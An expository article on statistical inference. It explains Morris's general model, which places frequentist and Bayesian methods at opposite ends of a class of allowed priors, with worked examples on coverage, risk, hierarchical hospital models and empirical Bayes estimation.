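# Combining frequentist and Bayesian inference: one general model with the two schools at its ends

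## Two ways to judge an inference

Statistical inference means learning about an unknown quantity from data that vary by chance. For example, a pollster questions 1,000 voters to learn about millions, and a laboratory estimates a sample's true weight from readings that differ slightly each time. Two schools disagree about how to judge such conclusions. Frequentist statistics judges a method by how it performs over many repetitions, whatever the true value is. Bayesian statistics puts a probability distribution on the unknown quantity before the data arrive, then uses the data to revise it.

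The Bayesian idea is older, dating from Thomas Bayes's paper of 1763, while Jerzy Neyman's theory of confidence intervals dates from 1937. Relations between the two schools were often hostile. Reid's *Distributions for Parameters* quotes Ronald Fisher's 1930 remark that many sound writers had found the Bayesian doctrine "fundamentally false and devoid of foundation". Bayesian methods have spread quickly since about 2003, according to *bayesics* (2026), which introduces a package for the statistical language R, but frequentist methods still dominate the life sciences.

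### What each school asks

Both schools start from a sampling model f(y | θ), which gives the probability distribution of the data y for each possible value of the unknown parameter θ. For a coin, θ could be the chance of heads and y the number of heads in 20 tosses.

To a frequentist, θ is a fixed, unknown number, and probability describes only what would happen if someone collected the data again. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of teaching notes adapted from work by the statistician Philip Stark, presents this as a game against Nature. Nature picks θ, and the analyst, who cannot see it, picks a rule for turning data into an estimate. The sampling model then produces data, and the analyst incurs a loss that depends on how far the estimate is from θ. The game repeats many times with new data and the same θ, and the analyst's average loss is the risk of the rule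 at θ. If the loss is the squared error, the risk is the mean squared error.

Some rules produce an interval instead of a single estimate. These are usually judged by their coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains θ. A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule whose coverage is at least 95% at every possible θ. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters*, stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of the interval from any one measurement. Reid compares the confidence level to a warranty on the procedure. Once the data are in, the resulting interval either contains θ or misses it.

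The Bayesian adds one ingredient, a prior: a distribution π(θ) for the parameter, set before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the sampling model:

π(θ | y) = f(y | θ) π(θ) / m(y), where m(y) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data, and m(y) only scales it so that the probabilities add up to 1. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives probability 95%. Reid's example is a 2020 household survey in Ohio of antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, whose analysts reported a prevalence of 1.3% with a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 2.7%. That 95% refers to the prevalence in Ohio, with the survey results held fixed. Most people want this kind of statement from a statistician, but Reid points out that the probability in it comes essentially from the prior, so the result depends heavily on which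 prior the analysts chose. In the extreme case of a point prior, which puts probability 1 on a single value, no data can change the posterior.

*Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) treats Bayesian methods as extensions of frequentist ones that make similar assumptions about how the data arise and add a prior. The two schools differ in what they allow to vary. A diagram in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) has parameter values along one axis and data along the other. Frequentist inference fixes a parameter value and runs across all the data that could have been observed, while Bayesian inference fixes the observed data and runs across parameter values.

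The two schools also place different obligations on the analyst. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, a discussion of a paper by Bradley Efron, writes that the frequency perspective requires comparing procedures in repeated sampling but can be neutral about where they came from. For a Bayesian, once the model and the prior are complete, the laws of probability determine how uncertain to be about everything unknown. This difference matters for combining the schools because a frequentist can take a rule that a Bayesian built, ignore the reasoning behind it, and test it like any other.

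### One measurement, two intervals

Suppose an instrument measures θ once with normal error of variance 1, so that Y ~ N(θ, 1), and the analyst's prior is θ ~ N(0, 1), which puts about 95% of the probability between −2 and 2. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (Burris and Hoff, 2018) uses this case to show how a credible interval behaves under frequentist testing.

The prior and the measurement have the same variance, so Bayes' theorem weights them equally. The posterior is normal with mean Y/2, halfway between the measurement and the prior mean of 0. Its variance is 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.707. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, so the 95% credible interval is Y/2 ± 1.386.

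Now fix θ and let only Y vary. The interval contains θ when Y/2 lies within 1.386 of θ, which is the same as Y lying within 2.772 of 2θ. Write Y as θ + Z, where Z is the measurement error. The condition becomes θ − 2.772 ≤ Z ≤ θ + 2.772, and since Z is a standard normal variable, the coverage at θ is

Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

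An alternative interval, Y ± 1.96, ignores the prior. It contains θ exactly when the error Z lies within 1.96 of zero, which happens 95% of the time at every θ. The point estimates are Y/2 with the prior and Y without it. The estimate Y/2 has mean squared error (1 + θ²)/4, the sum of its variance, 1/4, and its squared bias, θ²/4. The estimate Y has mean squared error 1 at every θ.

| True θ | Coverage of Y/2 ± 1.386 | Coverage of Y ± 1.96 | Mean squared error of Y/2 | Mean squared error of Y |
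|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% | 2.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% | 4.25 | 1 |

The 95% credible interval contains θ more than 95% of the time when θ is within about 1.13 of zero. Coverage falls quickly as θ moves farther from zero, because the prior pulls the interval towards zero and away from θ. At θ = 3, the interval contains θ less than half the time.

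Yet its coverage averages exactly 95% over the prior. Suppose we repeatedly draw θ from the prior and then Y from the sampling model. Among draws with the same Y, θ follows the posterior, so the interval contains it 95% of the time. This holds for every Y, so the interval contains θ in 95% of all draws. Among draws with the same θ, the share of intervals that contain it is the coverage at that θ. Averaging these coverages over the prior gives the share for all draws, which is 95%. Values of θ as far out as 3 lower the average very little, since the prior gives them a probability of only about 0.3%.

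Heinrich and colleagues prove this result in general but see little practical value in it for their field. Physicists often use a flat prior for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the rate of a particle process. Very large values then dominate the average, although the values of interest are small.

The interval Y ± 1.96 has constant coverage, but it is 3.92 units wide, 41% wider than the Bayesian interval's 2.77. Someone who believes the prior can also object that its credibility, the posterior probability that it contains θ, varies with the data, just as the Bayesian rule's coverage varies with θ. If Y = 4, the confidence interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96, but the posterior is centred on 2 and gives that interval a probability of only about 48%. If Y = 0, the same rule gives an interval with a posterior probability of 99.4%. Heinrich and colleagues note that, outside a handful of special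 cases, no interval rule can keep both coverage and credibility constant, even with a free choice of prior.

### Which values of the parameter count

Frequentists and Bayesians accept both calculations but disagree about which values of θ should count when judging a method. The credible interval has 95% coverage when averaged over the N(0, 1) prior, but 41% when averaged over a point prior at 3, because that average is the coverage at θ = 3.

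Frequentists commonly require the guarantee to hold for every value of θ, because nobody knows the true one. Heinrich and colleagues report this as the usual requirement in particle physics, but they concede in a footnote that it may be over-cautious. They reason that coverage dips at different values of θ in different experiments, so the experiments measuring one quantity could together reach nominal coverage even if each falls short in a few places. They add that most frequentists in their field do not accept this argument.

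Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, point out that textbooks describe repeating one experiment with one fixed θ, which hardly anybody does in practice. Statisticians instead use a method repeatedly on different problems, each with its own θ, and Neyman himself gave this as the motivation for the frequentist principle. The textbook version became standard because a method that covers θ 95% of the time at each fixed value also does so over any series of different problems. The converse fails, since a method can average 95% coverage over different problems and still cover less often at some values of θ.

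Bayarri and Berger give the example of an interval for a success probability based on 50 trials. Its coverage reaches 100% at the ends of the range but falls to 88.4% when the true probability is 0.049 or 0.951, so a strict reader of the textbooks would call it an 88.4% interval. They instead average the coverage over a neighbourhood of each value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and this average stays close to 95% throughout. They think a practical frequentist should be content with that.

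The argument works well for the success probability, where the dips are narrow and any realistic spread of problems smooths them out. It is much weaker for the credible interval above, whose coverage keeps falling as θ moves away from zero. Averaging over values of θ around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 only raises the coverage from 41% to about 42%. The verdict on this interval therefore depends on how often values near 3 come up, and on what happens when they do. Burris and Hoff observe that policy decisions often target outlying groups, and those are the groups for which such intervals fail.

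Bayesians also have reason to care about repeated performance. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, imagines a computer program that helps its users state their priors and then gives them credible intervals. If the program reports 90% confidence on average but only 70% of the intervals contain the true value, something is badly wrong with it, however coherent each analysis was. A likely cause, according to Berger, is that people tend to make their priors too narrow when they express their beliefs. Any argument for committing to a single prior has to account for this tendency.

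### Many parameters at once

With one measurement, the prior can look like just the analyst's opinion. It becomes more concrete when there are many parameters of the same kind. The *Surgical* example in the manual for BUGS, a program for Bayesian computation, covers twelve hospitals that performed heart surgery on babies. Each hospital has its own true death rate, and its number of deaths varies by chance around the number expected from that rate.

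One option is to treat the twelve rates as unrelated, with a separate uniform prior for each. The manual calls it more realistic to assume that the rates are similar in some way, and uses a two-level model to do so. At the lower level, each hospital's deaths follow from its own rate. At the upper level, the rates come from a common distribution in which their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of death to the chance of survival) are normal with mean μ and variance A. Quantities like μ and A that govern the distribution of the parameters are called hyperparameters. In the single-measurement example, μ and A were assumed to be 0 and 1.

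The upper level pulls the hospitals' estimates toward the estimate for a typical hospital, which is about 7.3%. Hospital 1 recorded no deaths in 47 operations. With a separate uniform prior, its estimated death rate would be 1/49, or about 2%. The two-level fit in Mamba's *Surgical*, a version of the example for another program, gives it 5.4%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 9.2%. Hospital 8 had 31 deaths in 215 operations, and its estimate drops from the raw rate of 14.4% to 12.2%. Hospital 4 had 46 deaths in 810 operations, and its estimate rises only from 5.7% to 6.0%.

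Medicare, the US public health insurer, has used models of this kind to report on hospitals, and some of the people affected objected that the method hides the performance of small ones. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012), a review that Medicare commissioned, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues defended the approach, arguing that rates from a few cases are so unstable that moving them further towards a common target should bring them closer to the truth. But they wanted Medicare to consider different targets for different types of hospital, in effect doubting that a single upper-level distribution fits them all.

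For hospitals, an average over θ has a plain meaning because the rates belong to real institutions. A regulator who publishes thousands of intervals may care mostly about average coverage, while the staff of one unusual hospital will care about coverage at their own rate. Average coverage also depends on how accurate the hyperparameters are. In the single-measurement example, if the values of θ came from a distribution with variance 4 instead of 1, the credible interval's average coverage would fall from 95% to about 78%.

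The analyst doesn't know μ and A, so, as with θ, we must ask which distributions for these hyperparameters a method has to allow for. Morris's general model places the two schools at opposite ends of that choice.

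## Writing both schools as one general model

Morris (1983) set out the model in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, which reviews ways to estimate many similar quantities at once, such as incomes in thousands of small areas or false alarm rates at New York's fire alarm boxes. Statisticians of both schools already gave such parameters a distribution. Morris asked which distributions a procedure has to allow for, and the answer can range from one to all of them.

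### Two random draws and a class of distributions

The model consists of two random draws:

θ ~ π, with π in Π,

Y | θ ~ f(y | θ).

A distribution π produces the parameter θ, and the sampling model f then produces the data Y. The analyst sees Y and wants to learn this value of θ. The model adds an allowed class Π, which contains every distribution for θ that the analyst is prepared to consider. The analyst knows Π but not which member of it produced θ, so a procedure t can use Π but cannot depend on π, and it must perform well for every distribution in Π.

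Performance means average loss, as before, except that the average now covers both draws:

r(π, t) = E_π E_θ L(θ, t(Y)).

Here L(θ, a) is the loss from giving the answer a when the parameter is θ. The inner expectation, E_θ, averages the loss over the data with θ fixed, which gives the ordinary frequentist risk. The outer expectation, E_π, averages that risk over θ drawn from π. Each procedure therefore has one risk for each π in Π.

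Intervals work the same way. A rule C that turns data into a set of parameter values is a confidence region with respect to Π, at level 1 − α, if

P_π(θ ∈ C(Y)) ≥ 1 − α for every π in Π.

The probability is again over both draws. A confidence level depends on the interval rule and the class, so the same rule can have 95% confidence for one class and far less for another.

The single measurement from the previous section shows this. There Y ~ N(θ, 1), and the prior was N(0, 1). Now keep the prior mean at 0 but let the variance A be unknown, so that Π contains N(0, A) for every A from zero upwards. The estimate Y/2 misses θ by (Z − θ)/2, where Z is the measurement error. Since Z has variance 1 and θ has variance A, the miss is normal with mean 0 and variance (1 + A)/4. That variance is also the risk of Y/2 under squared error. The interval Y/2 ± 1.386 contains θ with probability

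2Φ(2.772/√(1 + A)) − 1.

| Variance A | Coverage of Y/2 ± 1.386 | Risk of Y/2 | Risk of Y | Lowest possible risk if A were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 78.5% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 62% | 2.50 | 1 | 0.90 |

Y/2 is the better estimate only when A is below 3. The interval covers θ at least 95% of the time only if A is at most 1, and its coverage tends to zero as A grows. Coverage falls more slowly than it did for fixed values of θ. At A = 9, θ is typically about 3 from zero, yet the interval covers it 62% of the time, against 41% when θ is exactly 3, because many of the draws are closer to zero.

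Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, call these two kinds of test Model-I and Model-II evaluations. A Model-I evaluation is conditional on the parameter, so only the data vary. A Model-II evaluation is conditional on the hyperparameters, here the mean 0 and the variance A, and redraws both θ and the data, as in the table above. Their Model-III adds a prior for the hyperparameters, and they use it mainly to construct procedures that they then test under the first two.

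### The two ends

At the Bayesian end, Π has a single member. The risk is then one number for each procedure, and Bayes' theorem allows us to write it as

r(π, t) = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, t(y)) π(θ | y) dθ ] m(y) dy.

The inner integral is the expected loss under the posterior given y. Minimizing it separately for each y minimizes the whole integral, so the best procedure is the one a Bayesian would use. If the single member is N(0, 1) and the loss is squared error, the best procedure is the posterior mean, Y/2, with a risk of 0.5. Morris says this corresponds to Bayesian inference in "its textbook version", a qualification that allows for Bayesians who consider more than one prior.

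At the frequentist end, Π contains every point prior. If π puts all its probability on a value θ₀, the first draw is always θ₀ and the outer average has no effect. The risk r(π, t) becomes the ordinary risk at θ₀, and the condition on intervals becomes the usual definition of a confidence interval, with coverage of at least 1 − α at every θ₀. The interval Y ± 1.96 meets this condition, but Y/2 ± 1.386 does not, since its coverage is only 11% at θ = 4.

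At the Bayesian end, each procedure has a single risk, so the best procedure, if one exists, is the one with the smallest risk. At the frequentist end, each procedure has a risk for every θ, and the risks of different procedures cross. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always answers 3 has zero risk at θ = 3, so no sensible rule can beat it there. Frequentists therefore need a further criterion, such as minimax, which selects the procedure whose worst risk is smallest. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, describes the same scale using sets of priors, where a set containing one prior leads to the Bayes risk and the set of all priors leads to the frequentist minimax criterion.

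### Point priors, mixtures and hyperparameters

Morris puts only the point priors at the frequentist end, whereas Lim puts all priors there. The two versions make the same demand. Any distribution for θ is a mixture of point priors, meaning that it picks a point at random and then puts all the probability on it. If c(θ) is the coverage at θ, the coverage under π is

∫ c(θ) π(θ) dθ,

the same kind of average that gave 95% for the N(0, 1) prior earlier. An average cannot fall below its lowest component, so an interval that covers 95% of the time at every point does so under every π. In the other direction, the class of all distributions includes the point priors, so a guarantee for the whole class is also a guarantee at every point. The same argument works for a ceiling on risk.

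This is also why a guarantee at every point carries over to a series of different problems. Berger adds that the problems may differ in type and confidence level. A guarantee for a smaller class carries over only if the parameters in the series behave like draws from a member of that class.

In 2008 Morris restated the model in terms of the hyperparameters. A frequentist considers all possible distributions for the hyperparameters, which are mixtures of point priors. A subjective Bayesian allows only one, the prior at the top level of the model. Empirical Bayes and other approaches fall between these extremes, restricting the distributions in some way.

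The averaging argument applies here too. If A is 0 half the time and 9 the other half, the coverage of Y/2 ± 1.386 is the average of 99.4% and 62%, or about 81%, which is higher than at A = 9 alone. An interval that has at least its stated coverage at every fixed value of A therefore has it under every distribution for A, so a frequentist can test the interval by fixing the hyperparameters and checking its coverage at each of their possible values.

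Any restriction stated in the 2008 terms translates into a class Π in the 1983 terms. This is because each value of the hyperparameters gives one distribution for θ, and a distribution for the hyperparameters averages these into another distribution for θ. For a single measurement with an unknown prior mean μ and variance A, the frequentist ends of the two versions coincide exactly, because setting A = 0 turns N(μ, A) into a point prior at μ, and μ can be any number.

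With many parameters, a guarantee for every value of the hyperparameters can be weaker than a guarantee for every possible set of parameters. In the example of the twelve hospitals, all the death rates share one μ and one A. Setting A = 0 makes the twelve rates equal. But no value of the hyperparameters, and no mixture of values, can put probability 1 on hospital 12 having a much higher rate than the other eleven, because the model treats the hospitals alike and gives the same probability to hospital 3 being the outlier. To reach the frequentist end of the 1983 version, the analyst would have to drop the shared distribution and treat the twelve rates themselves as the top-level unknowns. The 2008 wording permits this, since Morris requires two levels only conceptually, but anyone who claims a frequentist guarantee should say whether it covers every value of the hyperparameters or every possible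 set of parameters.

### What a larger class costs

Enlarging Π strengthens the guarantee, because it must hold for more distributions, but fewer procedures satisfy it. Any procedure that satisfies it for the larger class also satisfies it for the smaller one, but some satisfy it only for the smaller one.

For the single measurement, the width can be calculated from intervals of the form bY ± c, where b sets how far the centre moves towards zero. The difference θ − bY has variance (1 − b)²A + b², which is largest when A takes its largest value in the class, M. Choosing b = M/(1 + M) minimises this largest variance, which is then also M/(1 + M). The shortest interval of this form with at least 95% coverage across the class therefore has half-width 1.96 × √(M/(1 + M)).

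| Allowed values of A | Centre of the interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.5Y | 1.386 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5Y | 1.386 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.8Y | 1.753 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.9Y | 1.859 |
| All | Y | 1.960 |

The interval built for A = 1 covers θ more than 95% of the time when A is smaller, so the analyst can allow those smaller values without changing the interval. Allowing values up to 4 makes it 26% wider. If the analyst puts no limit on A, only the classical interval is left, because any b other than 1 leaves a term (1 − b)²A that grows without bound as A increases. Assuming that θ comes from a normal distribution centred on zero then gives the analyst no advantage.

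That result depends on having only one measurement, which provides little information about A. With several parameters, the spread of the measurements provides information about A that a procedure can use. Morris proposes intervals for this case that are typically shorter than the standard ones for each parameter, while allowing every value of A. He notes that no such improvement is possible for every parameter at the frequentist end, where nothing averages over θ. The gain comes from restricting Π, and he warns that the claimed performance is invalid if Π lacks distributions that adequately represent the actual parameters.

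### Earlier methods on the same scale

Others had worked between the two ends before Morris. He cites I. J. Good's 1965 book and a 1972 paper by Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith, who dealt with uncertainty about π by placing a second-stage prior on the members of Π. If the analyst accepts that prior as final, the class shrinks to one member, the average of the original members, and the analysis is at the Bayesian end.

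This average can still behave quite differently from a simple prior. Suppose that A is either 1 or 9, with equal probability. A measurement of 1 makes the smaller variance more likely, and the posterior mean is 0.64. A measurement of 4 makes the larger variance more likely, and the posterior mean is about 3.47. The estimate keeps 64% of the first measurement and 87% of the second, because the measurement now also affects how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the prior mean. A statistician may instead use the second-stage prior only to build a procedure, and then test that procedure at every value of A, as Morris and Lysy do, which puts the same calculation in the middle of the scale.

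Gamma-minimax, for which Morris cites a 1970 paper by Jackson and colleagues, keeps the whole class Π and chooses the procedure whose worst risk over Π is smallest. In the running example with A between 0 and 4, that procedure is 0.8Y. Its risk is 0.64 + 0.04A, which peaks at 0.8 when A = 4, and no procedure has a lower risk at that point. The prior N(0, 4) is the least favourable in the class, meaning that the best procedure for it has a higher risk than the best procedure for any other member. The gamma-minimax estimate is the posterior mean under this prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows more generally that a least favourable prior supports the gamma-minimax rule, and that its posterior gives a Bayesian justification for the rule's answer after the data arrive. Someone who only wants protection against the worst case therefore acts like a Bayesian with a particular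 prior, though not necessarily one that anybody believes.

James Berger's robust Bayes work of the early 1980s also belongs here. He examined how r(π, t) changes as π varies over a restricted family or over all priors. Herbert Robbins, who coined the term "empirical Bayes", usually let the parameters have any distribution, as long as they all shared it.

Bayarri and Berger describe another approach, restricted risk Bayes, which uses two points on the scale at once. The analyst has a single prior but considers only procedures whose frequentist risk stays within some limit. With the prior N(0, 1), any such limit rules out Y/2, because its risk grows without bound as θ moves away from zero. Bayarri and Berger call the approach a hybrid and note that attempts at such compromises have had little effect on statistical practice.

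They also warn that the name "empirical Bayes" is a poor guide to what an analyst has done. Many people now use it for approximate Bayesian analyses that estimate the hyperparameters from the data without examining performance in repeated sampling. An analysis's position on Morris's scale depends on the distributions over which its author is prepared to defend it, not on the method of calculation.

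### Averaging over the data or conditioning on them

All the definitions so far average over data that could have occurred, which is too weak a requirement to produce Bayesian intervals at the Bayesian end. Suppose Π contains only N(0, 1), and a rule reports the whole number line unless Y falls in the lowest 5% of its distribution, in which case it reports an empty set. The reported set contains θ exactly 95% of the time, so the rule satisfies Morris's condition, but it is useless. The interval Y ± 1.96 also satisfies the condition, although its posterior probability of containing θ changes with the data. A Bayesian wants 95% probability given the observed data, which the condition does not require.

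Frequentists also condition on some features of the data. A statistic is ancillary if its distribution does not depend on the parameter. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to use a precise instrument or a crude one. The toss is ancillary, and many frequentists would judge the measurement only by the accuracy of the instrument the laboratory used. According to Morris, Joe Hill showed in a 1986 dissertation at the University of Texas and a 1990 paper how the general model extends to ancillarity, information (how much the data can reveal about an unknown) and other fundamental ideas.

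One way to extend ancillarity is to call a statistic ancillary if its distribution is the same for every prior π in the class Π. If Π contains all the point priors, this is the usual definition. If Π contains only one prior, every statistic is ancillary, including the complete data set, and conditioning on that gives the posterior. Both schools would then follow the same rule of conditioning on ancillary statistics, and they would condition on different amounts of the data only because they allow different classes of priors.

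Between the ends, the estimate can depend on whether the analyst looks for the worst case before or after seeing the data. Take the class with A between 0 and 4 again, and suppose that Y = 4. The gamma-minimax rule, chosen before seeing the data, gives an estimate of 3.2. An analyst who waits for the data has a set of posteriors, one for each A, with means from 0 to 3.2. For an estimate a, the expected squared error is a² if A = 0 and (3.2 − a)² + 0.8 if A = 4. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives an estimate of 1.725, and no value of A in between gives a larger error there. At the frequentist end, the second approach cannot choose between estimates. Data cannot change a point prior, so the worst expected squared error is infinite for every estimate.

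Lim argues for treating the advance version as the benchmark, because the other version can bring in beliefs outside the analyst's own set. In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to adopt a policy after a trial in a different population. The effect in the trial population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population lies within 1 of that. The official also believes that the effect in the target population averages zero. Its average must then be −t if the trial effect is −2 and t if the trial effect is 2, for some t between 1 and 3.

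Now suppose that the trial points to the right answer 80% of the time, and that the official adopts the policy whatever the trial shows. Before the trial, the expected effect is zero for every t, so the expected loss is also zero. An official who looks for the worst case after each result assumes t = 3 after a bad result, for an expected loss of 1.8, and t = 1 after a good one, for an expected loss of −0.6. These average 0.6, although every t allowed by the official's beliefs gives an average of zero. Lim concludes that analysts should condition in this way only if their set of priors has a special structure, in which the uncertainty concerns matters that the data cannot resolve. Conditioning is generally easier to compute, though, and it avoids plans that no longer look best once the data are in.

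In the general model, a procedure may come from a prior on the members of Π, but it doesn't have to. Morris expected some statisticians to argue for "Bayesian empirical Bayes" and others to resist it, and he wrote that the controversy between the schools "thereby remains unresolved". He added that Bayesians still abhorred averaging over possible data in applications, although many accepted one use of the distribution that a prior implies for the data, which was to check the prior.

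## Choosing which distributions to allow

An analyst who adopts Morris's model has to choose Π before calculating anything. An analyst who assumes less about the distribution of the parameters needs data from a larger number of similar problems to learn that distribution.

### One known prior

With a single prior, one observation is enough, and the gain in accuracy can be large. Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, gives an example with Poisson counts. The Poisson distribution describes the number of events in a fixed period when they occur independently at a steady rate θ. Suppose θ varies between units according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with mean 10 and variance 1. Using the count y to estimate θ gives a mean squared error of 10. Using the posterior mean, (y + 100)/11, reduces it to 0.91.

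The prior is hard to know. Robbins noted that if the true values of earlier parameters became known, their distribution could be used as the prior, but he thought this would be unusual. He also did not think the problem was solved by rules that prescribe a form for the prior, such as those of Harold Jeffreys. If the chosen prior is wrong, the procedure cannot correct it.

### A family with unknown mean and variance

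A parametric family fixes the shape of the distribution and leaves a few hyperparameters to estimate from the data. With normal measurements, the usual choice is N(μ, A) with both μ and A unknown. This can work with few units. Suppose the true values of ten units are drawn from N(μ, A), each measurement has variance V, and A equals V. The raw measurements have a mean squared error of V. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls each measurement towards the group mean, reduces this to 0.65V by Morris's formula. An analyst who knew μ and A could reach 0.5V.

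Fixing the shape of the distribution also allows extrapolation, with some risk. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked Ronald Fisher how many new species further trapping would bring. Efron and Hastie (2016), in the chapter *Empirical Bayes*, compare two ways to answer. One uses only the numbers of species caught once, twice and so on, and its predictions become unstable for periods longer than the original two years. Fisher's method, which assumes that capture rates follow a gamma distribution, predicts 123 new species in four more years. Efron and Hastie call such answers reasonable but not necessarily dependable, because the gamma prior is "a mathematical convenience, not a fact of nature".

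A wrong shape does less harm than one might expect, at least on average. Morris stated a theorem about this in his 1983 review and proved it in *Natural Exponential Families with Quadratic Variance Functions* (1983). It has four conditions:

- The data Y are a single number whose distribution belongs to a natural exponential family, a broad class of standard distributions.
- The variance of Y is at most a quadratic function of its mean. Six families qualify, including the normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma.
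- The analyst is estimating the mean θ of Y under squared error.
- Π contains every prior with a given mean μ and variance A.

Each of these families has a conjugate prior, which gives a posterior of the same form. The conjugate prior is normal for normal data and gamma for Poisson data. The theorem is that the posterior mean under the conjugate prior is minimax over Π.

The posterior mean under the conjugate prior is a weighted average, (1 − B)Y + Bμ, so its risk is (1 − B)² times the average sampling variance, plus B²A. The sampling variance is a quadratic function of θ, and the average of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and variance of θ. The risk is therefore the same for every prior in Π. No procedure has lower risk than this posterior mean under the conjugate prior, so none can have a lower worst-case risk over Π.

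An analyst who has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape will therefore not have a larger average squared error than expected. Morris suggests that this should hold approximately when the data give reasonably accurate estimates of μ and A.

The analyst may still miss a large gain. Suppose V = 1, 99 parameters in 100 are exactly 0, and the rest are 10 or −10 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the conjugate rule is Y/2, with a risk of 0.5. This risk is the weighted average of a mean squared error of 0.25 for the zeros and 25.25 for the others. Someone who knew the shape of the distribution could tell the two groups apart from the measurements and estimate θ with almost no error.

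The theorem also doesn't apply to intervals. If eight in nine parameters are 0 and the rest are 3 or −3, the mean and variance are again 0 and 1, but the 95% credible interval Y/2 ± 1.386 has average coverage of about 93%.

### Any common distribution

Robbins assumed only that all the units share one distribution. For Poisson counts, he showed that the posterior mean depends on the prior only through m(y), the probability that a randomly chosen unit has count y:

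E(θ | y) = (y + 1) m(y + 1) / m(y).

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior mean is the integral of θ × e^(−θ)θ^y/y! over the prior, divided by m(y), the marginal probability of count y. Since θ × θ^y/y! equals (y + 1) × θ^(y+1)/(y + 1)!, the posterior mean is (y + 1) m(y + 1)/m(y). The analyst doesn't need to know the prior, because the share of units with each count estimates m. If N(y) units have count y, the estimated posterior mean is (y + 1) N(y + 1)/N(y).

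Efron and Hastie apply the formula to one year of claims by 9,461 car insurance policyholders, using data from a 1996 book by Carlin and Louis. They compare the results with those from a gamma prior whose two hyperparameters they fit to the same counts. The last row of the table extends both calculations to the one person with seven claims.

| Claims this year | Policyholders | Expected claims next year, Robbins | Expected claims next year, gamma prior |
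|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

For people with no claims, the estimated rate is 1 × 1,317/7,840 = 0.168 claims a year. For people with one claim, it is 2 × 239/1,317 = 0.363, far below one a year. Both estimates are based on large counts and are close to those from the gamma prior.

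The formula breaks down at the other end of the table. For people with five claims, it gives 6 × 4/4 = 6, but it would have given 3.6 if one of the four people with six claims had made five instead. A true posterior mean always rises with y, whatever the prior, but the estimate falls from 6 at five claims to 1.75 at six and 0 at seven.

Robbins proved that, for each fixed count, the estimate converges to the true posterior mean as data accumulate, whatever the prior. He left open whether its risk also converges to the lowest possible risk. A procedure whose risk does so is called asymptotically optimal. In Morris's notation, this means that r(π, t_k) tends to r(π, t_π) for every π in Π, where t_k is the procedure based on k units and t_π is the best procedure when π is known.

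Recent work has measured how fast this convergence is. *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods* (Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu, 2022) discusses the regret, which is how much a procedure's risk exceeds that of someone who knows the prior. With n units, the regret of Robbins's estimator for each θ shrinks in proportion to (log n/log log n)²/n if θ has a known upper limit. If the prior is unbounded but its tail falls off at least exponentially, the rate is (log n)³/n. No estimator can guarantee a faster rate over either class of priors.

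The class still needs some limit on its tails. *Empirical Bayes estimation* (2022) considers priors assumed only to have a bounded p-th moment, the average of θ^p. Unless p is greater than 2, Robbins's original estimator is inconsistent for this class, meaning that its regret need not approach zero as the number of units grows.

One remedy is to estimate the prior first and then apply Bayes' theorem. Nonparametric maximum likelihood, for example, selects from priors of any shape the one that makes the observed counts most probable. The resulting estimates rise with y, as they should, and Jana and colleagues prove that they achieve the same regret rates as Robbins's estimator for both classes.

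The number of units matters more than these rates suggest. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, applied Robbins's formula to the 501 species in Corbet's data after smoothing the counts, and small bumps in the fitted curve produced large waves in the estimates. With a smooth parametric prior, he got useful results from as few as 15 units in a simulated normal example. He has also remarked that James–Stein estimation works with about 10 problems, while Robbins's form seems to need hundreds or thousands. Morris notes that it may be hard to find that many problems whose parameters all share one distribution.

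### Any values at all

The widest choice doesn't assume that the units share a distribution, and a procedure that guards against the worst case for each unit separately can't use data from the others. Jana and colleagues predicted the goals of 745 ice hockey players in the 2018–19 season from their totals the season before. The minimax estimator, which guards against the worst prior on scoring rates from 0 to 50, had a root mean squared error of 8.62. Three methods that estimated a common prior from the data had errors of about 6.0.

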